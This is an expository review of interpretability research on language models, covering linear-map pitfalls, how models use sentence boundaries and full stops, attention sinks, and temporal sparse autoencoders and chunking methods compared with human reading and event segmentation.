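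Even a linear map can appear to support a false hypothesis. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that English does not have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("The woman next to the counter are"). They found a linear map in a Pythia model that seemed to confirm the rule. It tied a direction in the activations that separated the sentences by gender to another that made plural verbs more likely. They call the result a parasite feature. Linguistic theory would have excluded this feature from the start, since gender does not determine verb number in English.

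A plausible hypothesis can mislead researchers more easily. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of map seemed to find the step of carrying the one in two-digit addition. Swapping in "no carry" for 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps of this kind often worked. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions the map had found, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This is strong evidence that the model does not need those dimensions to add, but not proof, because other parts of the model can compensate for their removal. In the key example, researchers should likewise remove the candidate direction and check whether the model loses track of what Mara believes.

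### From a finding to a claim about mechanism

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw on problems neuroscientists have already faced to propose principles for deciding what such results support. The most general principle is that a result depends partly on how researchers measured it. In the key example, they might get a different result if they replaced the activation with noise instead of the activation from story B, or scored the probability of "box" instead of the final answer.

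The choice to study a neuron, a direction or a circuit is also a hypothesis. DAS searches for directions, so finding one for Mara's belief does not show that a direction is the best description of the mechanism. Neuroscientists have read information about a task from the prefrontal cortex even after leaving out the neurons that respond selectively to that information. Anyone who studied only those neurons would miss part of how the brain stores it.

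Because a model may contain information that it does not use, researchers also need to link what they find to later activations or behaviour. But even a successful intervention does not establish what the component does. Suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, yet singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so the immediate effect exaggerates the region's own contribution. Hu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to state exactly what operation they think a component performs, then predict where and when an intervention should have an effect and what it should not change. For example, changing Mara's belief should change where she looks but not where Tom looks.

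Knowing what each part does is not enough to explain how the parts work together. In mice preparing to move after a delay, silencing a motor area on one side of the brain disturbed its activity only briefly. When researchers silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the delay ended, which suggests that each side can restore the other. In a language model, one component might record Mara's belief and another might read it when the model reaches the question. Researchers could test this by blocking the path between the two components.

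Finally, Hu and colleagues recommend checking what stays the same across conditions, and revisiting the original choice of what to study if the result is unexpected. They cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm stays fairly consistent across training and model size, even when the components that carry it out change. A second model might therefore track Mara's belief in different layers and with different attention heads, so researchers who repeat the test should look for the same variable rather than the same location.

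## Do language models gather information where readers pause?

### Where readers pause and where stories divide

People look longer at a word that ends a clause than at the same word in the middle of one. Psychologists call this the wrap-up effect, but they disagree about what readers do with the extra time, according to Meister and colleagues. Readers may be working out how the clause relates to earlier ones, resolving a problem they had put off in the hope that later words would solve it, or checking for inconsistencies so that they don't have to reread the clause.

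Most studies of reading times leave these words out. Meister and colleagues analysed them in six sets of English data to see whether the pause depends on what came before it. Their measure adds up the surprisals of the words in the sentence so far:

INF(k) = Σ sₜᵏ

Here sₜ is the surprisal of word t, and a larger k gives more weight to the most surprising words. A sentence with four words at 5 bits each and a sentence with words at 1, 1, 1 and 17 bits both total 20 when k = 1. When k = 2, the first totals 100 and the second 292.

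The measure often improved predictions of reading times at the ends of sentences and clauses, but helped much less for words in the middle. In most datasets it worked better with k above 1, though the difference was often within the margin of error. Readers therefore seem to pause longer after a sentence with a few very surprising words, which fits the idea that they use the pause to resolve earlier difficulties.

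On a larger scale, people divide a story into events, such as a train ride or a visit to a restaurant. *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans* (Michelmann, Norman and colleagues, 2023) uses data from 205 people who listened to a seven-and-a-half-minute story and pressed a key whenever one meaningful unit ended and another began. On the first listening, they marked an average of 26 boundaries, with individual totals from 3 to 86. Their key presses still clustered at 19 places, so people agree far better on where the main boundaries fall than on how many there are.

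A long-standing theory says that people notice a boundary when their predictions start to fail. Surprisal may be the wrong measure of that failure, since an unusual name can be very surprising but change little about what happens next. *The Metastable Mind* (2026), a review, cites evidence that Bayesian surprise, which measures how far new information changes a listener's expectations, better predicts event boundaries.

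Michelmann and colleagues also asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to copy out the story and start a new line at each new event. It produced 23 events, and across the stories they tested, its boundaries were closer to the human consensus than the average individual's were. It divided two longer stories much more finely than the consensus did, into 88 events against 43 and 139 against 30. This similarity in behaviour reveals little about the mechanism, because GPT-3 had seen a great deal of text in which writers start a new paragraph when the scene changes. (A newer interpretability tool, Temporal Feature Analysis, recovers event boundaries from activations.)

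### How far back a prediction reaches

If sentence boundaries matter to a model, its next prediction should depend more on the current sentence than on earlier ones. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, tested this in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, two small models, in English and Chinese. They gave a model 100 words of text and recorded its probabilities for the next word. Then they kept only the last few words intact and removed, shuffled or replaced everything before them. The difference between the two predictions is the local-prediction deficit:

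deficit = JS(prediction from the full text, prediction from the altered text)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. As Liu and Ding increased the number of intact words from 1 to 20, the deficit shrank, dropped sharply once the intact words covered the whole current sentence, and then levelled off. A version of GPT-2 with random weights showed no such drop, so the models must have learned this pattern in training.

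Liu and Ding gave a similar task to 100 people, who read Chinese texts and wrote a continuation. Their deficit also dropped, but less sharply, and the drop began one word before the intact text reached the start of the sentence. Liu and Ding suggest that people could infer from the context where the sentence had begun, while the models relied on punctuation.

A second experiment supports this explanation for the models. When Liu and Ding deleted the last punctuation mark from the input, the drop at the boundary nearly disappeared. When they kept the punctuation but replaced nouns and verbs to make the sentences meaningless, the drop shrank but remained. The effect also varied between punctuation marks. A comma followed by a conjunction such as "and" produced a clear drop in Chinese, but in English the drop was weak for Qwen2.5 and absent for GPT-2. In Chinese, a complete sentence typically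 follows the comma, so the models may have learned what a comma usually signals in each language.

The human wrap-up effect also shrinks when experimenters remove the final full stop, and some psychologists have attributed it to a simple reaction to seeing punctuation. Liu and Ding point out that language models respond to punctuation without seeing it.

But people can identify breaks without sentence punctuation. In *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026), He, Homan and Hinzen reanalysed an experiment in which 50 listeners marked breaks in natural speech while looking at a transcript with no sentence punctuation. Listeners were more likely to mark a break where fewer grammatical relations remained unfinished, even after the analysis allowed for intonation and grammatical boundaries. ESI (2026), a brain-research institute in Frankfurt, also reports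 research in which syntax limited when and how far people predicted upcoming words.

Liu and Ding's results show that a model's next word depends mainly on the current sentence, but not where the model keeps information about earlier sentences. Finding that out requires looking at the model's activations.

### What a full stop contains

By 2023, researchers had evidence that language models' representations of punctuation marks contain more than the marks' own meaning. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Tigges and colleagues, who found information about a sentence's sentiment at punctuation marks, and by Marks and Tegmark, who found information there about whether a statement is true.

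Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of all the preceding text a single token's activations contain. They combined the token's activations from every layer into one list of numbers and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the earlier text from it. The score for token i is

Cᵢ = −log P(earlier text | activations of token i)

A lower score means a better reconstruction. Determiners (words such as "the"), prepositions and punctuation had the lowest scores, and nouns and adjectives had the highest. A copy of a language model can guess plausible text by itself, but that ability alone would not explain why it did better with some kinds of token than with others.

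The result fits poorly with the comparison to readers, though, because wrap-up happens at the ends of clauses and "the" rarely ends one. A simpler explanation for both "the" and the full stop is that tokens with little meaning of their own may have more room in their activations for information about the context.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted tokens from the input and measured how much accuracy fell on two benchmarks, MMLU and BABILong. MMLU tests academic knowledge with multiple-choice questions. BABILong hides a few relevant facts in up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The table gives the fall in percentage points. Stopwords are common function words such as "the" and "and".

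| Model | MMLU, no punctuation | MMLU, no stopwords | BABILong, no punctuation | BABILong, no stopwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.2 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.1 | 6.5 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Removing punctuation lowered scores by about 1 point on MMLU and 3 to 5 points on BABILong. We would expect this if punctuation helps a model carry information across a long text, but people also find several pages without punctuation hard to follow. Deleting a full stop removes both any information the model stored there and the marker that a sentence has ended, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

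McCoy and colleagues studied full stops in seven models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27B. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence or list before a full stop from that full stop's activation alone. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was right every time, in every model and at all five depths they tried. It was typically right more than 85% of the time for lists of three to five nouns, and more than half the time for complex sentences. They counted an answer as right only if every word was correct and in the right place, so the activations contained much more than the gist.

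They then asked what form the information takes. Their method approximates an activation by pairing each word with its position in the sentence and adding up the pairs:

activation ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is a list of numbers for the word, and rᵢ is a list for its position. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, while W and b convert the total into the model's own format. McCoy and colleagues compared several definitions of "position". For complex sentences, the approximation worked much better when position meant the word's place counted from both ends of the sentence than when it meant the word's grammatical role.

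A language model's representation of a full stop therefore seems to encode mainly the order of the words. This is quite different from wrap-up as psychologists describe it, since relating clauses or settling an ambiguity depends on how the words fit together. McCoy and colleagues also caution that a newly trained decoder extracted this information, so the experiment does not show that the language models themselves use it.

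Automatic searches also find features that are active at full stops. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists at least eight whose machine-written labels describe punctuation at the end of a sentence. These labels describe when a feature is active, so they don't show whether it carries information about the sentence.

### Does a model need its full stops?

*Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether models use this information. The researchers gave three models short reasoning problems with the answer true, false or unknown, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The models did little better than chance at first, so the researchers trained them on the task until their accuracy reached 93% to 96%.

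They then intervened at one layer at a time, in two ways:

- To test whether punctuation is necessary, they set the activations of the full stops and the question mark to zero and left all the others alone. If accuracy collapses, the model needed something at those positions.
- To test whether punctuation is sufficient, they set everything except the full stops and the question mark to zero. If accuracy stays high, those positions hold all that the model still needs.

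| | GPT-2 small | DeepSeek-Coder | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 1.3 billion | 2 billion |
| Context window (tokens) | 1,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| Weights trained on the task | all | a small added set | a small added set |
| Layers where punctuation is sufficient | 7 to 11 | first and last | 12, 15 and 17 |
| Layers where it is both necessary and sufficient | 5 of 12 | 1 of 24 | none |

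The GPT-2 result is weaker than it looks because much of it depends on the question mark. In the last five layers, the question mark was necessary and sufficient by itself. In the example problem, it is also the last token, which is where a model of this kind produces its answer. The information needed for the answer must reach that position by the final layers, so any other token there would probably have passed the same test.

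Full stops were necessary in layers 0 to 4 but not sufficient on their own, and even the finding that they were necessary is hard to interpret. At layer 4, GPT-2 could answer with every token except the question mark set to zero. But when the researchers zeroed only the full stops at that layer, accuracy collapsed. They then restored the other words a few at a time, and accuracy got worse as they restored more. The question mark evidently still held the information the model needed, so missing information can't be the whole reason the model failed. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark.

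They also didn't report how much damage comes from zeroing an equal number of ordinary words, so we can't tell how much of the harm is specific to punctuation.

### Attention sinks

Full stops may matter to a model for a reason unrelated to what they contain. An attention head's weights always add up to one, so its attention has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Models learn to send it to a token where it does little harm, called an attention sink. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token of a text receives the most attention in 98% of attention heads in Llama and other widely used models. One definition in the survey counts a token as a sink if it attracts about 1,000 times the average attention.

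Punctuation can attract attention in the same way. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that in NLLB-200, a translation model, punctuation marks receive attention in proportion to how common they are in the training text. So heavy attention to a full stop is poor evidence that the model stores a summary there.

Sinks could also explain the puzzle in GPT-2. If its heads normally send spare attention to full stops, setting the full stops to zero may redirect that attention to the remaining words. Having more words left would then mix in more irrelevant material, which matches the fall in accuracy that Chauhan and colleagues saw. Confirming this would require measuring the attention itself.

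Swapping activations avoids most of the problem, because the full stop stays in place and only its activation changes. Chauhan and colleagues took a prompt that began "Dave is nice.", replaced the activation at the first full stop with the one from "Ben is purple.", and asked "Is Ben purple?" In DeepSeek, about 20% of the answers matched the inserted sentence when the swap was made in the early layers, about 60% when it was made at layer 4, and about 20% when it was made in later layers. The effect in GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4. In Gemma, the swap had almost no effect.

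The researchers also swapped the words of the first sentence and left its full stop alone. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, this swap worked well in the early layers but much less well from about the layer where the full stop's influence peaked. Together, the two results suggest that these models copy information from the words to the full stop in the first few layers. The full stop's influence is brief, so they presumably copy the information onward soon after. These results are the best evidence that any of these models uses a full stop as a gathering point, and they make DeepSeek look much more like GPT-2 than the zeroing tests did.

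It is unclear why Gemma differs. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that smaller models with shorter context windows need to compress information early, but they call this speculative. The effect does weaken as the models get larger, but context length doesn't fit the explanation, because DeepSeek has a longer context window than Gemma and shows the stronger effect. The models also differ in how they were trained. Gemma was trained partly to imitate a larger model, and GPT-2 was the only one of the three in which the researchers retrained all the weights on the task. Because the three models differ in so many ways, we can't tell from this experiment which difference matters.

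### Boundaries in reading times and in activations

He and colleagues compared self-paced reading times from the Natural Stories corpus with measurements from Qwen3-4B on the same text. Reading times rose towards the end of a sentence, peaked on its last word and fell immediately afterwards. The model's surprisal, which measures how hard each word is to predict, peaked one word later, at the start of the next sentence, where readers had already sped up.

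Its activations followed the readers' timing more closely. One of the measures was curvature, which describes how sharply the activations change direction from word to word:

curvature = 1 − cos(angle between the step into a word and the step out of it)

Curvature is 0 if the activations keep moving in the same direction and 2 if they reverse. It was lowest at the last word of a sentence. A measure of how many independent directions similar activations spread over was highest there.

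The researchers then tried to predict each measure from how many grammatical relations were open at a word, how many it completed and over what distance, and how well its meaning fitted the previous four words. Adding whether the word ended a sentence improved the predictions a lot for reading times and for the shape of the activations, but only a little for surprisal. Studying only the model's output would therefore have missed most of what changes at a boundary.

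These are correlations in a single model, and one choice in the analysis makes them hard to interpret. He and colleagues averaged the activation of each punctuation mark into that of the word before it. Their activation for the last word of a sentence therefore partly reflects the full stop, and anything unusual about the activations of full stops, including their use as attention sinks, would look like a change at the end of the sentence. Repeating the analysis with full stops kept separate would show how much of the pattern comes from the words.

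A model can also respond to boundaries without understanding what lies between them. In *Better Boundary Prediction Does Not Guarantee Better Structural Representation*, Zhou, Frohmann and colleagues (2026) removed the punctuation and capital letters from financial news articles and trained three models to restore them. The models improved at this by 10 to 16 points. If learning where sentences and phrases end had taught them how sentences are built, they should also have improved at tasks such as identifying who did what to whom.

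Across 17 other tasks and three models, only 9 of 51 scores went up, 2 of them significantly. On a test of whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, all three models got worse by at least 6 points. The declines may partly come from further training on financial news, since a model that received ordinary training on the same articles also got worse overall. The models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and Zhou and colleagues relied mostly on task scores to judge how well the models handled structure. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a model's sensitivity to full stops as a sign that it has analysed the sentence.

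### The first place with the whole sentence

The models in most of these studies process text from left to right, so the full stop is the first position that has access to the whole sentence. This is a good reason for a model to store information there, and it is unrelated to how people read. McCoy and colleagues give it as a reason for examining full stops, without appealing to human reading.

Like language models, readers receive words in order, but their memory of those words fades, so they have reason to finish processing a sentence before moving on. A model that can access every earlier word may benefit from summarizing the sentence, but it doesn't have to.

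Evidence from a larger model fits this account. McCoy and colleagues studied GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language. This time they replaced the model's activations for the input with approximations and let the model itself produce the answer. It did best when the approximation for every token included information about all the tokens before it. Information about earlier context was therefore not confined to full stops.

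They also edited the input by changing activations. Changing the activation at a word's own position was nearly enough to replace that word with another, so GPT-OSS apparently gets a word's identity mainly from that position. Moving a word to a different role, such as making an adjective describe the subject instead of the object, also required changing the activations of later tokens. Information about structure seems to be spread along the sentence, with no sign that the model gathers it only at the end.

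Two experiments could separate the explanations more cleanly. The full stop in "Dr. Smith" is often the same token as the one that ends a sentence, so comparing them would show whether a model responds to the punctuation mark or to the end of the sentence. BERT, one of the models that Zhou and colleagues trained, processes text in both directions and can use the whole sentence at every word. If it also gathered information at full stops, left-to-right processing could not be the reason.

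The most direct comparison with readers would use Meister and colleagues' finding that people pause longer after a sentence with a few very surprising words. Left-to-right reading could explain why a model uses the full stop, but it doesn't obviously explain why the model would do more there after an uneven sentence than after an even one with the same total surprisal. Since He and colleagues already have surprisals and activations for the same stories, they could check whether the change at the boundary is also larger after uneven sentences.

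## What appears when the analysis tool assumes chunking or prediction?

The experiments on full stops tested a hypothesis about sentence ends using methods that treat a full stop like any other token. The experiments could therefore fail, and one did when swapping the activation at a full stop in Gemma changed almost nothing. Researchers can also build the cognitive idea into the tool. For example, a tool can divide every activation into an expected part and an unexpected part. It will return both parts for any model, even one with random weights, so the division alone is not evidence about how the model works.

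Averaging carries the same risk. Suppose someone suspects that a list of daily measurements contains a slow trend, and replaces each measurement with the average of the last 50 to bring the trend out. Neighbouring averages share 49 of their 50 values, so even if the measurements are pure noise, neighbouring averages have a correlation of 0.98 and the new curve drifts slowly. The drift is therefore not evidence of a trend. It would be more interesting if the averages predicted something outside the list, such as the next day's rainfall.

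Analysis tools that aren't based on a cognitive idea also rest on assumptions, and an idea such as chunking or prediction may be a better assumption. So we have to work out which results follow from a tool's design and which depend on the model.

### What an SAE assumes about time

Predictive processing is the theory that the mind constantly anticipates its input and mainly registers what it did not anticipate. Someone who hears "salt and" expects "pepper", so "pepper" adds little information, while "petrol" would add a lot. On this view, a listener's state combines slowly changing context with unexpected information that changes from word to word.

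Standard SAEs make no such distinction. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, trace this to the training objective, which adds up the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty of each token separately. They interpret the penalty, λ‖z‖₁, as a prior, which sets how probable each list of feature strengths z is before anyone looks at the data. For a text of T tokens, adding up the penalties is equivalent to multiplying probabilities:

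P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ Πₜ exp(−λ‖zₜ‖₁)

Because the joint probability has a separate factor for each token, the prior treats feature activations at different tokens as independent. The penalty for using a cheese feature at the next token is therefore the same whether the last ten sentences were about cheese or lawnmowers. The factors also all have the same form, so the prior allows for no more active features at the five-hundredth word than at the first.

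In the two models that Lubana and colleagues examined, however, the activations of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, 500 random directions would account for only about 22%. The activations also varied in more independent ways later in a text. This is a problem for an SAE limited to a fixed number of features per token. If activations in some region vary in 30 independent ways, no single set of 20 features can describe the whole region, so the SAE has to switch between sets. Two nearly identical activations may then appear to have different features.

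However, data can override a prior. Each activation reflects earlier text, so an SAE can find similar features at related tokens without having any memory. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) checked this with ordinary SAEs. After a feature had been active, later activations continued to point along its direction for a while. This effect faded more slowly in ordinary documents than in texts assembled from unrelated sentences. Earlier feature strengths also helped reconstruct later activations, but only if they came from the same document. The models' activations therefore contain the slow signal, and ordinary SAEs pick up some of it.

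### Splitting an activation into predictable and novel parts

Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, gives context a place of its own. It writes each activation h as the sum of a predictable part and a novel part, both built from the same dictionary D:

h ≈ Dzₚ + Dzₙ

The tool computes the predictable part first. It converts each earlier activation into feature strengths, then uses attention to take a weighted average of them:

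zₚ = Σᵢ aᵢ φ(Dᵀhᵢ)

The sum runs over the earlier tokens, φ is a simple encoder that removes negative values, and the weights aᵢ add up to 1. An earlier token has more weight if it matches the current one better. The tool then subtracts the predictable part and gives what is left to a standard SAE:

zₙ = σ(Dᵀ(h − Dzₚ))

where σ keeps only the strongest features. Training minimises the error of the two parts together, and only the novel part has to be sparse. Lubana and colleagues still assume that the novel part is independent from token to token, which they acknowledge may be wrong.

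Suppose a story takes place in a kitchen and the current word is "dog". Two earlier tokens have kitchen features of strength 4 and 2, and the tool weights them equally, so the predictable part has a kitchen feature of strength 3. If the current activation has a kitchen feature of strength 3 and a dog feature of strength 2, the novel part contains only the dog feature.

Unlike a listener, who predicts a word before hearing it, the tool can compute the predictable part only after it has the word "dog", because the weights depend on the current activation. It finds what earlier tokens can supply once the new token is known, which may be more than anyone could have guessed beforehand.

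The researchers trained the tool and three kinds of SAE on a billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The tool's reconstruction error, where 0 is perfect, was 0.139 on stories, 0.139 on web text and 0.152 on code. The best SAE, BatchTopK, which caps the average number of active features, had errors of 0.152, 0.139 and 0.149, so the split barely reduced accuracy.

But the tools did not have equal resources. Luo and colleagues, who developed a rival tool, counted 1.11 billion parameters in Temporal Feature Analysis and 75.5 million in a standard SAE with the same dictionary size. Temporal Feature Analysis also used about 3,700 entries per token, compared with about 20 for the SAE. When they limited each tool to its 20 largest entries, Temporal Feature Analysis explained 29% of the variance in Gemma's activations and the BatchTopK SAE explained 72%. Lubana and colleagues answer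 this kind of objection by arguing that the entries in the predictable part rise and fall together. Within a text, these entries vary in only about 20 to 30 independent ways, so the predictable part is simpler than the number of entries suggests.

### Slow signals, events and garden paths

To test whether the predictable part carries context, Lubana and colleagues separated the activations for each text into slow and fast changes. They then compared each set of changes with the features from every tool, using a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the same tokens resemble each other in both representations.

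| | Slow changes | Fast changes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |

We would expect most of this pattern from the design. Averaging over earlier tokens smooths out fast changes, and subtracting that smooth signal leaves the fast changes behind. The result was not certain, because the attention weights can shift abruptly. Still, a fair comparison would first average the SAEs' features over earlier tokens too.

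The tool's assumptions do less to determine the size of the predictable part. It made up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, but the novel part dominated in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context that is no longer needed to predict the next word. But training can also fail. In some runs the novel part suddenly became dominant even in layers where the split normally worked, so one failed split is weak evidence about a layer.

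The next test, which was closer to human perception, used 50 short stories in which events change suddenly. GPT-5 wrote the stories and labelled the boundaries between events. In the predictable part, tokens from the same event resembled each other much more than tokens from different events. In the novel part and the SAEs, most pairs of tokens had little in common. A version of the tool that could only predict had more than twice the error, but it still produced blocks of similar tokens that roughly followed the events.

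Distance could explain some of this difference. Two tokens from the same event are usually closer together than two from different events, and averages taken at nearby points in a text cover mostly the same words. Random boundaries would therefore produce some of the same difference. A better test would compare pairs of tokens a fixed distance apart, such as ten words, with and without a boundary between them. It could also use the boundaries that Michelmann and colleagues' listeners marked, instead of GPT-5's labels and deliberately abrupt stories.

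Lubana and colleagues also tried garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat". Readers first take "the old man" as a person, then have to start again because that reading leaves the sentence without a verb. In the correct reading, "the old" means old people and "man" is the verb. GPT-5 generated 50 sentences of this kind and 50 controls without the ambiguity, such as "The sailors man the boat".

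For each sentence, the researchers averaged the features over the subject ("The old"), the verb ("man") and the object ("the boat"), and measured how similar these averages were. They reasoned that a tool that captures the right structure should link the verb more strongly to the object than to the subject, and should do so equally in garden-path sentences and controls. The similarities from the predictable part were nearly the same in both kinds of sentence, while those from the SAEs differed greatly. They concluded that the predictable part reflects the correct reading.

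The measure can't support this conclusion. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations for the first five words can't depend on what comes later. "The old man the boat belonged to waved" begins with the same five words, but "man" is a noun here, and any tool would find exactly the same similarities among those words in both sentences. At most, the measure can show which reading the model favours by the word "boat". A tool that is insensitive to the ambiguity would also give similar results for garden-path sentences and controls. To find out which reading a model settles on, researchers would have to examine later tokens or intervene, as others have done by tracing circuits for such sentences.

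The only intervention in *Priors in Time* uses a different task. Lubana and colleagues placed nine unrelated words, such as "apple" and "car", on a three-by-three grid and took a random walk of 500 steps, writing down each word they landed on. Given enough of this list, Gemma-2-2B starts to predict words that are neighbours on the grid. A plot of the predictable part showed the grid clearly. They then replaced the representation of the last word with that of another word on the grid, to see whether Gemma would predict the new word's neighbours. This worked for four of the nine words, although two of those four also responded to changes in the novel part. With the SAEs, it worked for none. The experiment is fairly good evidence that the predictable part contains something Gemma uses to track its place on a grid, but nobody has run the equivalent test for events or garden-path sentences.

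### What does averaging achieve by itself?

Other researchers have built assumptions about time into SAEs in other ways. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) starts from a distinction in linguistics between the meaning of a passage, which changes slowly, and its grammar, which depends mostly on nearby words. The method reserves 20% of the features for meaning. Training rewards these features for being similar at neighbouring tokens and different in unrelated texts. The reserved features were also better than those of ordinary SAEs at identifying the subject of an exam question. This result is more informative than their smoothness, because the training rewarded smoothness directly but included no subject labels.

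Luo and colleagues object that researchers who decide in advance which features should be slow bring their own bias into the result. In their Persistent SAE, each feature has a running state, and training determines how long it lasts:

new state = λ × old state + (1 − λ) × current strength

When λ is 0.9, just under half of the old state remains after seven tokens. When λ is 0.14, about the median in Pythia-160M, only 14% remains after one token. Most features were fast and a few were slow, and the distribution was nearly the same from five different starting points. When Luo and colleagues measured how long signals lasted in the activations themselves, features with a higher λ did last longer. The two groups in Bhalla and colleagues' tool should also have differed, but they were not clearly separated.

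The slow features were active unusually often at punctuation and conjunctions, and the fast features at nouns. Nothing in the design favours punctuation, so this is independent support for the idea that models handle context at such tokens, though the evidence is only correlational.

Luo and colleagues also ran a necessary control for the results on slow signals. They took an already trained BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B and averaged its features over time, with λ fixed at 0.9. Then they trained probes on these averages to identify the current subject in a text that switched between exam subjects. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

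| | Variance explained | Probe score, 1% of features | Probe score, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| The same SAE, averaged over time | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest features first | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Plain averaging identified the subject better than the Persistent SAE did when all the features were available, but it lost more than half of the detail in the activations. The Persistent SAE kept that detail and concentrated the information about the subject in a small set of features, which makes it easier to find. A clear display of topics is therefore not enough to show that a tool has captured something ordinary SAEs miss.

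A running average can show more structure than the model has at that point. Using one text made of four sentences on different subjects, Luo and colleagues measured how much more similar tokens from the same subject were than tokens from different subjects. The difference was 0.57 for the running states of the slow features, but only 0.03 for the strengths of the same features at single tokens. The tool produced the larger difference by adding up weak signals across tokens. Gemma might do something similar through attention, but the tool's running state is not part of Gemma.

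Their intervention avoids this problem by changing Gemma's own activations. They gave Gemma transcripts of AI agents, some of which contained a prompt injection. This is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. They asked Gemma whether the transcript contained an attack, and pushed the activation at the end of the question along a direction built from slow features. This moved the answer towards "yes" or "no" more consistently than directions from ordinary SAEs did, even when the transcript continued for 350 tokens after the attack. So the slow features correspond to directions that affect Gemma's answers, whether or not Gemma keeps a running state like the tool's.

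### Chunks as places that activations return to

People make long sequences manageable by grouping familiar patterns into chunks. Someone remembering FBINASACIA can store three names instead of ten letters. *A Unified Account of Concepts and Chunks* (2026) describes a chunk as a compression device because one symbol replaces a list of parts, and contrasts this with language models, which keep every token. Limited memory is therefore a poor reason to expect chunks in a model.

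Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) give a different reason in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*. Their reflection hypothesis is that the activity of a well-trained network mirrors the regularities in its training data. If the word "cheese" recurs in the text, a similar pattern of activity should recur in the network. Researchers could then divide the network's activity into recurring pieces, as people do with sights and sounds, even if the network itself does not group anything.

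Wu and colleagues define a chunk as a region around an average. They choose a subset of neurons, C, and calculate the mean activity m of those neurons. An activation h belongs to the chunk if

‖h_C − m‖² / d ≤ Δ

where h_C is the activity of the chosen neurons, d is the number of neurons in the whole activation and Δ sets the size of the region. Suppose that a network has four neurons and a chunk covers two of them, with mean activity (2, −1) and Δ = 0.05. Activity of (2.3, −1.1) gives (0.09 + 0.01)/4 = 0.025, which is inside. Activity of (3, −1) gives 0.25, which is outside. A feature that is a direction can be weakly or strongly present, but an activation is either in a chunk or not.

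They find chunks in three ways, depending on the size of the network and whether they have labels:

- Discrete sequence chunking suits small networks. It rounds each neuron's activity to one of a few levels, so that the whole state becomes a string of digits, then repeatedly merges strings that often occur next to each other. Many language models' tokenisers build words out of letters in much the same way.
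- Population averaging needs a label, such as every place where "cheese" occurs. It averages the activations at those places and keeps the neurons that stay close to their average each time.
- Unsupervised chunk discovery needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of typical activations by making each real activation as similar as possible to its nearest entry.

### Inserting chunks into a network

The simplest experiments used a 12-neuron network that read one letter at a time and predicted the next. Its training text contained the pattern ABCD among long runs of E. Wu and colleagues could identify the current letter perfectly from the string of digits describing the network's state. They could also control its predictions. When they inserted the state that normally goes with B and gave the network the letter C, it predicted D.

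Much of this follows from how such a network works. It computes its prediction from just its previous state and the current letter, so if both are the ones that normally come before D, it has to predict D. The experiment adds only that an approximate state is enough. Similarly, a network that repeatedly receives the same letters will tend to repeat its states, even if it has learned nothing.

An untrained network is therefore the right control, and Wu and colleagues included one. They used the words ABCD, CDAB and AB, in which the letters CD sometimes end a word and sometimes begin one. The untrained network's activity was more repetitive than the trained network's. The trained network had more distinct states and a larger dictionary of chunks, presumably because it had to distinguish the two uses of CD. This difference supports the reflection hypothesis better than the repetition does. However,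 the trained network's dictionary was also larger than the real vocabulary, which may be an artefact of the clustering.

In another experiment, the network learned ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, then had to learn the combination ABCDLMN. Each time D arrived, the researchers inserted the state that normally leads to L. The network made better predictions than one without the inserted state, and inserting the corresponding letters instead did not produce the same benefit. But the inserted state supplied the right answer at the difficult step, so the experiment shows only that a network can reuse a chunk when somebody inserts it. It doesn't show that the network would do so by itself.

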